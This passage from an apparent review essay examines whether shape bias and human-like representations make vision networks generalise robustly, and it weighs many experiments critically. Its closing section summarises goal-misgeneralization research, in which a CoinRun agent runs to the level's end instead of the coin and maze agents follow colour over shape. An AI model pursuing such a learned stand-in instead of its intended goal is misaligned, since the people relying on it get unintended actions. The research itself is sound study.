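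Jang and Tong trained CNNs on a mixture of clear and blurred photographs because much of what people see is blurred, especially away from the centre of gaze. The networks became more sensitive to shape and more robust to several kinds of visual noise. Lu, Thorat, Cichy and Kietzmann (2025) extended this idea to a schedule modelled on infant vision, in which sharpness, contrast and colour improve during training. They reported a very strong shape bias and better resistance to corruptions and attacks. Both methods hide fine detail for some of the training. A network that has learned to classify images without fine detail should do better when noise covers it up, and it could do so without having learned anything about whole objects.

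### Learning from a camera that registers only change

An event camera has pixels that send a signal only when their brightness changes, so the edge of a moving object produces a burst of signals and a blank wall produces none. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used a network trained on event data to train another that takes ordinary photographs as input, a procedure called distillation. The event data came from an event camera recording ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor, so every photograph had a matching event version.

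The student, a ResNet-34, learned from two signals at once. One was the usual label. The other was the teacher's full list of class probabilities, which indicates what a given cat also resembles to a network that has seen mostly edges. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \alpha T^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

with α = 0.2 and T = 3, where T is a temperature that evens out the probabilities. The teacher's part therefore had a weight of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, against 0.8 for the labels. The student's shape bias rose from 21.2% to 37.5%, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. That is a noticeable cost, though the teacher itself was right only 48.4% of the time.

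The student did better than a standard network on greyscale images, images with shifted colours, sketches and very small adversarial changes. It was more vulnerable to severe pixelation, which breaks up edges, and showed similar sensitivity to changes in contrast and to elastic warping. For corruptions like pixelation and JPEG compression, Kihara and colleagues report the share of ordinary accuracy that remains, which can make the less accurate network look more robust. A network that falls from 73.9% to 50% keeps 68% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 69.7% to 48% keeps 69% but ends up less accurate.

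The control experiments are more informative than the main result. One student learned from a teacher trained on edge drawings of the photographs, and another from a teacher trained on a crude imitation of event data, made by taking the difference between two altered views of the same photograph.

| Teacher | ImageNet | Sketches | Points lost to very fine noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 23.7% | 29.6 |
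| Event data | 69.7% | 28.1% | 12.2 |
| Edge drawings | 71.1% | 27.9% | 35.5 |
| Imitation event data | 71.8% | 20.5% | 10.7 |

The student of the edge-drawing teacher had a shape bias of only 27.0%. It matched the event-trained student on sketches but did worse than the standard network under fine noise. Training on the imitation data instead improved resistance to fine noise but not performance on sketches. So a network can gain either benefit without the other.

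Some of the gains also shrank when the researchers trained both networks with a better, modern recipe. The advantage on sketches fell from 4.4 points to 2.0, the advantage under attack disappeared, and the gap in ordinary accuracy grew to about five points.

### Learning from descriptions of the classes

Ordinary labels don't indicate that a cat is more like a fox than like a teapot. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of supplying such information from a language model with fixed weights.

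In explicit guidance, the language model turns a short description of each class into a vector. For every batch of N images, the researchers calculate how similar each image's visual features are to every other's (the matrix S<sub>v</sub>) and how similar the descriptions are (S<sub>l</sub>). An extra loss pulls the first towards the second:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l\rVert^2$$

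Implicit guidance adds no loss. It passes the visual features through a frozen piece of the language model on their way to the classifier.

Both kinds of guidance moved the networks towards shape on cue-conflict images, and both helped on stylised images. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, explicit guidance raised accuracy from 58.7% to 65.6% and implicit guidance raised it to 60.0%. When these networks were tested on renditions, accuracy rose from 10.6% to 15.0% with explicit guidance and to 12.1% with implicit guidance. However, implicit guidance lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, another standard collection, from 94.8% to 93.4%.

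The two tests closest to concept misgeneralization used training data with a built-in shortcut. In one, networks classified faces as male or female after training mostly on blonde women and non-blonde men. In the other, they classified birds that usually appeared against a matching background of land or water.

| Test group | Standard | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without blonde hair | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
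| All faces | 61.3% | 72.1% | 75.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| All birds | 62.6% | 64.3% | 65.2% |

These are real improvements, but the networks still misclassified four out of five waterbirds on land. It's also hard to attribute the improvements to shape, because the shortcuts are hair colour and scenery, which the guidance could have weakened without making the networks rely more on shape.

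The gain may not depend much on what the descriptions mean. Gowda and colleagues repeated the face test with descriptions assigned to the wrong classes and still got 68.9%, which is about 70% of the full gain. A language model with random weights gave 67.3%. They conclude that the content of the descriptions matters, since the correct ones scored highest and the wrong ones made results worse on CIFAR-10. But for the faces, most of the benefit seems to come from adding almost any extra constraint.

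### Stylisation without the shape, and shape without the stylisation

Stylized-ImageNet removes texture as a cue and also exposes the network to a far greater variety of surfaces. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) designed training sets that separate these two changes.

To show shape without varied surfaces, the researchers used an edge detector to turn photographs into white lines on black. To combine shape with varied surfaces, they applied painting styles to these edge maps. They also averaged each photograph with its stylised edge map, which varies the surface but leaves the original texture visible. They trained small ResNets on 20 ImageNet classes. After the first stage of training, all but the standard network also trained on ordinary photographs, which brought every network to about 87%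 accuracy on normal images, so differences in ordinary accuracy can't explain the differences in robustness.

They tested the networks on 100 cue-conflict images and on the 15 corruptions. The shape bias column below follows from their counts.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
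| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Blend | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers, but robustness fell slightly. Of all the special training sets, the blend gave the fewest shape answers and the best robustness. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is a by-product.

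But they rank the networks by how often each gave the shape answer, which puts the network trained on edge maps above the one trained on stylised photographs (46 against 34). The usual shape-bias measure reverses that order (75% against 94%), because the network trained on stylised photographs almost never gave the texture answer.

Suppose a network is shown 100 cue-conflict images and gives the shape answer for 20, the texture answer for 60 and some other answer for 20. Suppose also that after special training it still gives the shape answer for 20, but gives the texture answer for 10 and some other answer for 70.

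| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 / 80 = 25% |
| After | 20 | 10 | 70 | 20 / 30 = 67% |

The shape bias has nearly tripled only because the network has stopped recognising textures. It recognises exactly as many shapes as before, so it might do no better on hairless cats than it did at the start.

Mummadi and colleagues' main conclusion holds on either measure. Edge maps raised both the number of shape answers and the shape bias without improving robustness, and the blend scored lowest on both among the specially trained networks. They found much the same pattern with 200 classes and with several other architectures. Stylising photographs with other photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings.

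In another experiment, they retrained only the scale and offset of the standard network's normalization layers, which control how strongly each filter's output counts. Retraining them on blurred images raised accuracy under blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. Retraining them on stylised images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 on a larger set of 400 cue-conflict images. Since the filters themselves hadn't changed, a standard network apparently already detects much of what it needs to handle blur and classify by shape, but gives it too little weight.

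The choice of test limits what these experiments show. Noise and fog damage both texture and outline, so there's no strong reason to expect shape bias to help with them in particular. Even if it doesn't protect against noise, it may or may not help when an object keeps its shape but lacks its usual texture, as a hairless cat does.

### Forty-eight networks with the same architecture

Gavrikov and Keuper used a wider range of tests to compare 48 networks, all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without additional images, that differed only in how they were trained. Earlier comparisons had often mixed architectures, so differences in architecture could have produced a link between shape bias and robustness.

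Gavrikov and Keuper grouped the tests into four kinds. Ordinary tests used ImageNet's own test images, a relabelled version and a newer set collected in the same way. Robustness tests used two sets of corrupted images and a set of naturally difficult photographs. Concept tests used renditions, sketches and stylised images. The fourth kind was a weak adversarial attack. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure whether networks with a higher shape bias also rank higher on a test. Fifteen of the networks came from the adversarial training series, so they also reported results separately for these and the other 33.

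| Tests | All 48 | Adversarial training (15) | Other training (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | −0.76 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| Robustness | −0.53 | −0.91 | not significant |
| Concepts | not significant | not significant | 0.41 |
| Adversarial attack | 0.47 | not significant | not significant |

A higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary images in every group. Across all 48 networks, shape bias correlated positively with resistance to attack because adversarial training raises both. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 50% resisted attacks better than those with less or more. A rank correlation can't detect a curve like that.

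Individual networks with nearly the same shape bias can also differ widely in robustness. One ResNet-50 trained on noisy images had a shape bias of 51% and classified 44.4% of corrupted images and 20.0% of sketches correctly. Another, trained with a combination of two image alterations that were more varied, had a shape bias of 52% and classified 59.5% of corrupted images and 32.6% of sketches correctly. Shape bias would not have helped a developer choose between them. On the naturally difficult photographs, the network with the best score had a shape bias of only 17%.

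But the negative correlation with robustness doesn't show that relying on shape does harm. Networks with a high shape bias tended to be worse at recognising anything, and a network that fails on a clean photograph will usually fail on a foggy one. A partial correlation estimates what remains after allowing for this. If s is shape bias, r is robustness and a is ordinary accuracy, it is

$$\frac{\rho_{sr}-\rho_{sa}\,\rho_{ra}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sa}^2)(1-\rho_{ra}^2)}}$$

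Gavrikov and Keuper found an average correlation of 0.79 between ImageNet accuracy and most of the other tests. If we use that as a rough value for ρ<sub>ra</sub>, the result is (−0.53 + 0.60) / 0.40, or about 0.18, so the sign changes. This rough calculation suggests that much of the apparent harm reflects a general loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show a strong benefit either.

### Which shifts benefit

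Training on shape helps most when a shift changes surfaces but preserves outlines. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images classified 30.1% of sketches correctly, compared with 24.1% for the standard version, and 40.2% of renditions, compared with 36.2%, although it was 16 points worse on photographs. The event-trained network and the one taught from edge drawings also improved on sketches. *Do ImageNet-Trained Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2025) finds that networks which rely on particular texture-like frequency patterns can do well on shifted images that keep their texture, but that these patterns hurt their performance on renditions.

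Even here, how a network acquires its shape bias matters. Strong adversarial training produced a shape bias of 72% but reduced accuracy on sketches to 18.6%. The 0.41 correlation for concept tests may also be inflated, because one of the three sets consists of stylised images, on which networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet have an advantage.

Training on varied images improves robustness to noise whether or not it raises shape bias, as the results for the blend and the edge maps show. Training on stylised images alone reduced robustness to blur. It also lowered accuracy under the weak attack from 18.4% to 12.3%, so a strong shape bias does not protect against adversarial changes. Corruptions that break up outlines can hurt a shape-reliant network more than a standard one. When the new images are more photographs of the same kind, texture is still a good cue, and giving it up lowers accuracy.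 On the newer ImageNet test set, the network trained on stylised images scored 48.6%, compared with 63.1% for the standard one.

For misleading backgrounds and hair colour, the language-guided networks did improve, but nobody has shown that shape was the reason.

### What a causal test must hold fixed

Relying on shape may still prevent some errors. To show this, an experiment would need two groups of networks that differ in their use of shape and in as little else as possible. Both groups would need the same architecture, amount of training and accuracy on ordinary images. Their training images would also have to be equally varied, since variety alone can improve robustness. Researchers would have to count shape and texture answers separately, because otherwise the specially trained group could seem to use shape more when it had only become worse at recognizing textures.

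Li, Yu and colleagues trained a shape-only and a texture-only network on mixed images. The two networks' ordinary accuracy differed by only one point, but the shape-only network did better on corrupted images (47.6% against 41.8%) and on sketches (27.9% against 24.3%). This is some of the better evidence that the cue a network learns to follow affects its robustness. However, the shape-only network's labels stayed the same while the surface changed, so it also had practice at ignoring changes in surface. A network could learn to ignore such changes and still rely on local features such as ears and paws.

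Two more tests could distinguish between these explanations. One would use visual anagrams to check whether the shape-trained networks have learned more than local shapes. The other would reverse the shift by using images where texture stays reliable but shape is misleading, such as cats curled into unfamiliar positions or partly hidden behind furniture. If reliance on shape is the cause, the shape-trained networks should do worse on these images than the texture-trained ones. If they do better, the training has made them more robust in a more general way.

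## Whether similarity to human representations predicts robust generalization

Shape bias compares a network with people on only one pair of cues, and it predicts robustness poorly. Many cognitive scientists and neuroscientists make a broader comparison of which things a network and a person treat as similar. Someone who thinks a lizard is more like a dog than a fern will expect a new fact about dogs to be more likely to hold for lizards than for ferns. A network that groups things as people do might also extend its labels to new cases as people would, and so make fewer mistakes when conditions change.

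### How researchers measure similarity

A network's representation of an image is the list of numbers that one of its layers, usually a late one, computes for it. Nobody has a matching list for a person, so researchers compare the relations between images instead. In representational similarity analysis, they make a table of how different every image is from every other. For a network, the dissimilarity of two images is often 1 minus the correlation between their lists of numbers. For people, it can come from ratings, or from asking them to arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones lie close together. If a<sub>ij</sub> is the dissimilarity of images i and j for people and b<sub>ij</sub> is the same for the network, the similarity of the two tables is

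$$r = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(a_{ij}-\bar a)(b_{ij}-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(a_{ij}-\bar a)^2\;\sum_{i<j}(b_{ij}-\bar b)^2}}$$

Each pair counts once, so n images give n(n−1)/2 entries. Researchers often convert the entries to ranks before comparing them, because people and networks don't use the same scale. The global advantage index also compares distances, but only between figures that differ at a single level.

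In the simpler odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one least like the others. For a network, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar representations and count the third as its choice. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time. In THINGS, a large collection of such judgments, people disagree with each other often enough that even a perfect model would match only about 67% of their choices.

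Two further measures compare the labels that people and networks give. The first is error consistency, the chance-corrected agreement κ that Jaini and colleagues used for image generators. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports a κ of about 0.39 between two people on the usual set of altered images, so a network can't be expected to score much higher. The second measure, also used in that paper, is whether a network's uncertainty matches the spread of human answers, for example when 70% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 30% call it a dog.

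A network's behavior can become more or less like people's without any change in what the network has learned. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that removing fine detail from images is enough to make networks behave more like people.

Finally, researchers can compare a network with a brain, usually with inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. They can correlate the two tables as before, or fit a weighted sum of the network's outputs to the brain's responses and test it on new images. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* applied both methods to nine networks with between 8 and 201 layers. After training and fitting, all of them predicted IT responses well, despite their very different designs. However, fitting can amplify weak signals.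 If a network detects shape but hardly uses it, the fitted weights can still bring that information out, so a good fit is evidence that the network detects a feature, but not that it relies on it.

### Four images, two systems

Suppose one system judges images by shape alone, giving two images a dissimilarity of 0 if their outlines show the same animal and 1 if they show different animals. A second system does the same with texture. Both see four photographs. Images 1 and 2 show furry cats, and images 3 and 4 show bare-skinned elephants. An experimenter then swaps the surfaces of images 2 and 3, producing a cat with elephant skin and an elephant with cat fur.

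| Pair | Shape, before | Texture, before | Shape, after | Texture, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Correlation** | **1** | | **−0.5** | |

Before the swap, the two systems have identical tables, so their similarity is 1. After the swap, it is (−2/3) / (4/3) = −0.5. The correlation doesn't fall to −1 because images 1 and 4 still differ in both cues, as do images 2 and 3.

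The odd-one-out task gives the same result. Before the swap, both systems would pick image 3, the elephant, as the odd one out of images 1, 2 and 3. After the swap, the shape system would still pick image 3, but the texture system would pick image 2.

The toy network from the first cat-and-elephant example gave texture twice the weight of shape. Before the swap it would match the shape system perfectly, and after the swap their correlation would be 0. So a network can have a similarity of 1 on ordinary images whether it uses shape, texture or any mixture of the two. The judgments in THINGS have this limitation too. They cover 1,854 objects, or about 1.7 million pairs, but each object appears in one ordinary photograph, where a cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur.

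Comparing human and network representations can also miss differences that appear only on images nobody would think to include. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather and colleagues (2023) adjusted noise until a network's activity in a chosen layer matched its activity for a natural image. The network's later layers then responded to the two images in practically the same way. When the matched layer was a late one, people usually couldn't recognise the resulting image, and other networks often couldn't either. A network can therefore group natural images much as people do and still classify as a cat an image that looks to people like coloured static.

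### Similarity and robustness across 491 networks

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted how similarity should affect learning from a few examples. In their model, a teacher helps a student place a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to a cat than to a truck?" The student's own representation would give the opposite answer to a share ε of these questions. Each answer then carries

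$$C(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information, which is the standard formula for a noisy channel.

| Questions on which they disagree | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed per useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

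The table is symmetrical because a student that disagrees with the teacher 90% of the time can reverse every answer and agree 90% of the time. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore expected a U-shaped relationship, with networks very similar or very dissimilar to people learning faster than those in between.

They tested this on 491 networks trained on ImageNet, using over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. Few-shot learning performance on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, followed the predicted U shape. Accuracy on unusual images followed a similar pattern. The table gives averages for the five networks most similar to people, the five nearest the average and the five least similar.

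| Test images | Most similar | Average | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally difficult photographs | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The networks whose representations were most similar to those of humans did best on every test. But the least similar networks beat those of average similarity by at least 11 points, so similarity isn't necessary for robustness.

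It isn't clear that the theory explains the U. In the theory, a student does worst at 50% disagreement with its teacher. Sucholutsky and Griffiths instead measured each network's distance from the average network, which need not be near 50%. They also note that all the BEiT models, a family of transformers, had very low similarity and high few-shot accuracy. The left side of the U may therefore depend partly on how a few families were trained, and not on a student reversing its teacher's answers.

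The link with robustness is also weaker than it appears in the table. After allowing for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlations were 0.24 for difficult photographs, 0.17 for renditions and 0.19 for sketches, which is between 3% and 6% of the variation between networks. These correlations use the squared distance from average similarity, so a network that is unusually unlike people counts the same as one that is unusually like them. Using similarity itself gave a somewhat stronger correlation for the difficult photographs and slightly weaker ones for the other two.

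Similarity to human representations predicted about 20% of the variation in one-shot learning, where the network gets a single labelled example per class. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images people had judged. Networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet, or trained to imitate another network, tended to have both higher similarity and better few-shot learning. Those training methods could have produced the two improvements separately.

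### More accurate networks can be less similar

Other comparisons of existing networks disagree about whether similarity and performance go together. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that networks which generalised better were also more similar to each other and to brain activity measured in scans. But Fel, Rodriguez and others found in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) that, among 84 networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones tended to differ more from people in which parts of an image they relied on and how they used those parts.

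Linsley and colleagues described the same trade-off for the brain in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023). Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.92 between ImageNet accuracy and the ability to predict IT responses, although the link weakened among the best networks. Linsley and colleagues found that networks became worse at predicting IT responses as they improved further on ImageNet. More internet data, newer architectures and training without labels didn't solve the problem.

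A plausible explanation for both findings is that weak networks improve by learning to recognise objects at all, which brings them closer to people and monkeys. Once they recognise objects well, they can gain a few more points of accuracy by using cues that people ignore. Whether a study finds a positive or negative correlation would then depend on which networks it includes.

The result also depends on the kind of similarity. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) used TID2013, a collection of distorted photographs that people had rated for quality. ViTs matched these ratings less well when they were larger, trained for longer, or trained with stronger data augmentation or more regularisation. How people rate image quality has little to do with how they judge similarity between objects, such as whether a lizard is more like a dog or a fern, so a network could match people on one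 and not the other.

The evidence on adversarial robustness is also mixed. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) links it to similarity on some benchmarks among existing models. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from the monkey visual areas V4 and IT, and found that the training had made the networks' representations much less similar to those of ordinary networks but no more similar to the brain's. The title of a recent paper, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), states a similar conclusion about categorization.

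### Training networks on human similarity judgments

Existing networks differ in other ways besides how similar their representations are to those of humans, so comparing them can't show whether similarity itself makes networks generalize more robustly. To test that, researchers have to change the similarity and measure the effect on generalization.

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), by Lukas Muttenthaler and others, aligned networks' representations with human judgments using a method called gLocal. The method leaves a network's weights unchanged and applies a learned linear transformation to its representations, stretching and rotating them so that the distances between them better match human judgments. Optimizing only for this match damaged performance because it disturbed the fine distinctions between similar images, so gLocal also tries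 to keep each image's close neighbours where they were. It made the representations more human-like and improved few-shot learning and the detection of anomalous images.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes a larger project by some of the same researchers, who retrained the networks themselves. They started from a weakness in networks trained on class labels. A large ViT trained on ImageNet agreed with the human odd-one-out choice 93.7% of the time when two of the three images came from the same class, but only 35.5% of the time, barely above chance, when all three came from different classes. The network had learned to separate the classes but not how they relate to each other. A smaller ViT placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of shared texture, colour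 or background.

There are not enough human judgments to train a large network directly, so the researchers used a teacher network to produce more. The method, AligNet, has three steps:

1. They took SigLIP and learned a linear transformation of its representations from THINGS, which contains 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
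2. They sorted the ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the teacher's representations. They then drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's judgments.
3. They trained other networks to reproduce these judgments.

The teacher's judgments are probabilities, not just choices. If the similarities of the three possible pairs are 2, 1 and 0, for example, the teacher gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% of being the closest pair. For a batch of B triplets, the student's loss is

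$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_s^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_s^{\text{student}}\big) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The second penalizes large changes in the student's weights θ from their starting values θ<sub>0</sub>, so that the student keeps what it had already learned.

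To measure how much of the improvement comes from imitating a strong network, the researchers also trained students with a teacher that had never learned from human judgments. The table gives agreement with people on THINGS.

| Student | Before | Ordinary teacher | Human-aligned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| DINOv2-B | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
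| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |

About half of the ViT's improvement came without human data, but DINOv2 improved only with the human-aligned teacher. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that nine AligNet models also predicted IT responses better than their original versions did, although they were not trained on that task. The average correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.40.

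### What AligNet did for generalisation

The students also did better on several tests of generalisation. In one-shot learning, Muttenthaler and colleagues found an improvement in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Control students, trained to imitate the ordinary teacher, improved almost as much, and the researchers conclude that most of the gain came from the teacher and the method of imitation. Human data still added a small, statistically significant benefit, with better results in 80 of 110 comparisons.

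The researchers tested distribution shift with BREEDS, where a classifier might learn the class "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. All the AligNet students improved on all four versions of the test. Even the teacher improved when it trained on its own human-aligned judgments, which the researchers regard as a sign that the human data mattered.

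But BREEDS takes its images and classes from ImageNet, which is also the source of AligNet's triplets. During AligNet training, a student would have seen both poodles and Dalmatians and learned from the teacher that they belong close together. Only the simple classifier on top of the student's representations had not been trained on poodles. The test therefore rewards the kind of grouping that AligNet teaches. A ViT trained only on AligNet, starting from random weights, did as well as pretrained students on two of the four BREEDS versions, but much worse than they did on other sets of unusual images.

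On those other sets, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points for naturally difficult photographs, 1.8 for corrupted images and 1.4 for renditions. The SigLIP students got slightly worse on corrupted images and renditions. Renditions change surfaces more than outlines, so if AligNet had taught networks to rely on shape instead of texture, accuracy on renditions should have risen more.

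There is good reason to doubt that similarity to human representations predicts robust generalization. People asked to pick the odd one out of a lizard, a dog and a fern choose the fern because they know what all three things are. Their choice reveals how they group things, but very little about how they recognised the lizard. A student network can learn to group lizards with dogs and still identify a lizard by its scales. The judgments would have been more informative about the cue if they had included lizard-shaped objects without scales.

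### Some human judgments help and others do harm

The choice of judgments makes a large difference. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) cites Sundaram and colleagues (2024), who trained networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 on a different kind of triplet. People saw a reference image and two variations, and chose the variation that looked more like the reference. All three images had roughly the same content but differed in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects, so knowing the category didn't help.

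Training on about 14,000 of these triplets made networks better at counting in 35 of 36 comparisons, at estimating depth in 27 of 36 and at dividing images into regions in 16 of 20. The networks also became better at finding a particular item of clothing in a large collection of photographs. However, their accuracy at classifying ordinary photographs mostly fell. One likely reason is that two birds of different species in the same pose look alike to a person judging appearance, but a classifier has to tell them apart.

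Sundaram and colleagues then replaced the judgments but kept the number of triplets and the training method the same. Triplets from THINGS made counting and clothing retrieval worse. Judgments about small distortions had little effect, as did triplets made from ImageNet labels without human comparisons, so extra training of this sort doesn't improve counting by itself. With the original judgments, the benefit for clothing retrieval began to shrink after about 1,000 training steps, although the networks still did better than they had before the extra training.

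THINGS therefore harmed networks in one study and, through AligNet, helped them in another, but the studies used different methods as well as different tests. Muttenthaler and colleagues likewise found that training directly on THINGS almost always lowered one-shot accuracy on ImageNet. They saw the benefit when they used THINGS to adjust a teacher model and then generated new judgments for far more images. A network can match human similarity judgments on a small set of objects by distorting its representations of everything else.

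### Training on monkey neurons and human attention

Researchers can also use the activity of the visual system itself instead of people's judgments. MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain* describes how a group led by James DiCarlo trained a network to work more like the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. In the group's paper, Dapello, Kar and others report that making a network's representations more like those in macaque IT made the network more resistant to tiny adversarial changes and its behaviour more like people's. Because the researchers changed the similarity themselves, this is better evidence that similarity causes robustness than a comparison of existing networks. But resistance to adversarial changes doesn't show that a network would classify a hairless cat correctly.

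Fel and colleagues matched networks to people in another way. Their neural harmonizer trains a network to classify ImageNet photographs while relying on the parts that people marked as important for recognising the object. This made the networks both more human-like and more accurate, so the trade-off between the two that Fel and colleagues had found across existing networks can be avoided. Linsley and colleagues found that harmonized networks also escaped the trade-off between accuracy and similarity to IT.

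A more recent experiment had a different result. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trained a ViT to attend to images more as people do, then compared its accuracy with the original's on ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The paper used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the results fit one hypothesis than another. They can therefore provide evidence that two networks are equally accurate, whereas a standard analysis often can only fail to find a difference. The results on ordinary photographs were 222 times as likely if the two networks were equally accurate as if they weren't. The factor was 243 for corrupted images and 89 for ObjectNet. The paper presents this as good news because developers can make a network's attention more human-like without losing accuracy. The results are also clear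 evidence that this kind of similarity can increase without any gain in robustness.

*The Performance Cost of Representational Misalignment* trained more than 60 large vision models on the same kind of task while pushing their representations towards or away from a reference. If similarity is necessary for good performance, models pushed away should lose accuracy however well they are trained, but if it is a by-product, some of them should do just as well. Adding images with conflicting cues to such an experiment would also show whether pushing a network towards human representations changes which cue it follows. Comparing the regions that people and networks attend to can't show this, because a network could attend to a cat's head, as people do, and still recognise the cat by the fur there.

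## What local cue reliance means for AI alignment

A classifier that goes by fur gives the wrong label when it meets a hairless cat. AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend, is mostly concerned with systems that act. Local cues would matter there if such systems learned their goals in the way that classifiers learn their labels. The argument has four premises:

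1. People state goals in their own concepts. Someone who asks a robot to keep the cat safe means the animal, whatever its coat looks like.
2. A model may learn a stand-in, such as fur, that matches the concept throughout training.
3. The stand-in and the concept come apart when conditions change, or when a system searches hard for whatever scores best on the stand-in.
4. A capable system then pursues the stand-in.

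The vision experiments are good evidence that models learn stand-ins for human concepts and that these can fail under new conditions. Adversarial examples also show that a search can find images that fit a network's rule but not the human concept. A classifier only labels what it is given, though, so researchers need experiments on agents to show that a system will pursue a stand-in.

### The agent that ran past the coin

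*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its weights to collect more reward. In CoinRun, one of the video games used, the program starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward.

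The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the researchers measured how often this happened with an invisible coin. The agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, which suggests that the coin had some influence on its behavior.

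The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. A single training run had therefore produced two different stand-ins for getting the coin, "go right" in the actor and "be at the wall" in the critic.

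Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned to go for the coin after it continued training in the changed levels without reward. Both remedies let the agent see levels where the coin was not at the end.

CoinRun supports the general argument about stand-ins more than any claim about local cues, because position isn't a texture. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the vision work. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently relying on colour more than shape.

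In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a problem with this test. The agent saw a shrunken version of the screen, on which lines disappeared about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The researchers redrew the objects to remove this difference and trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

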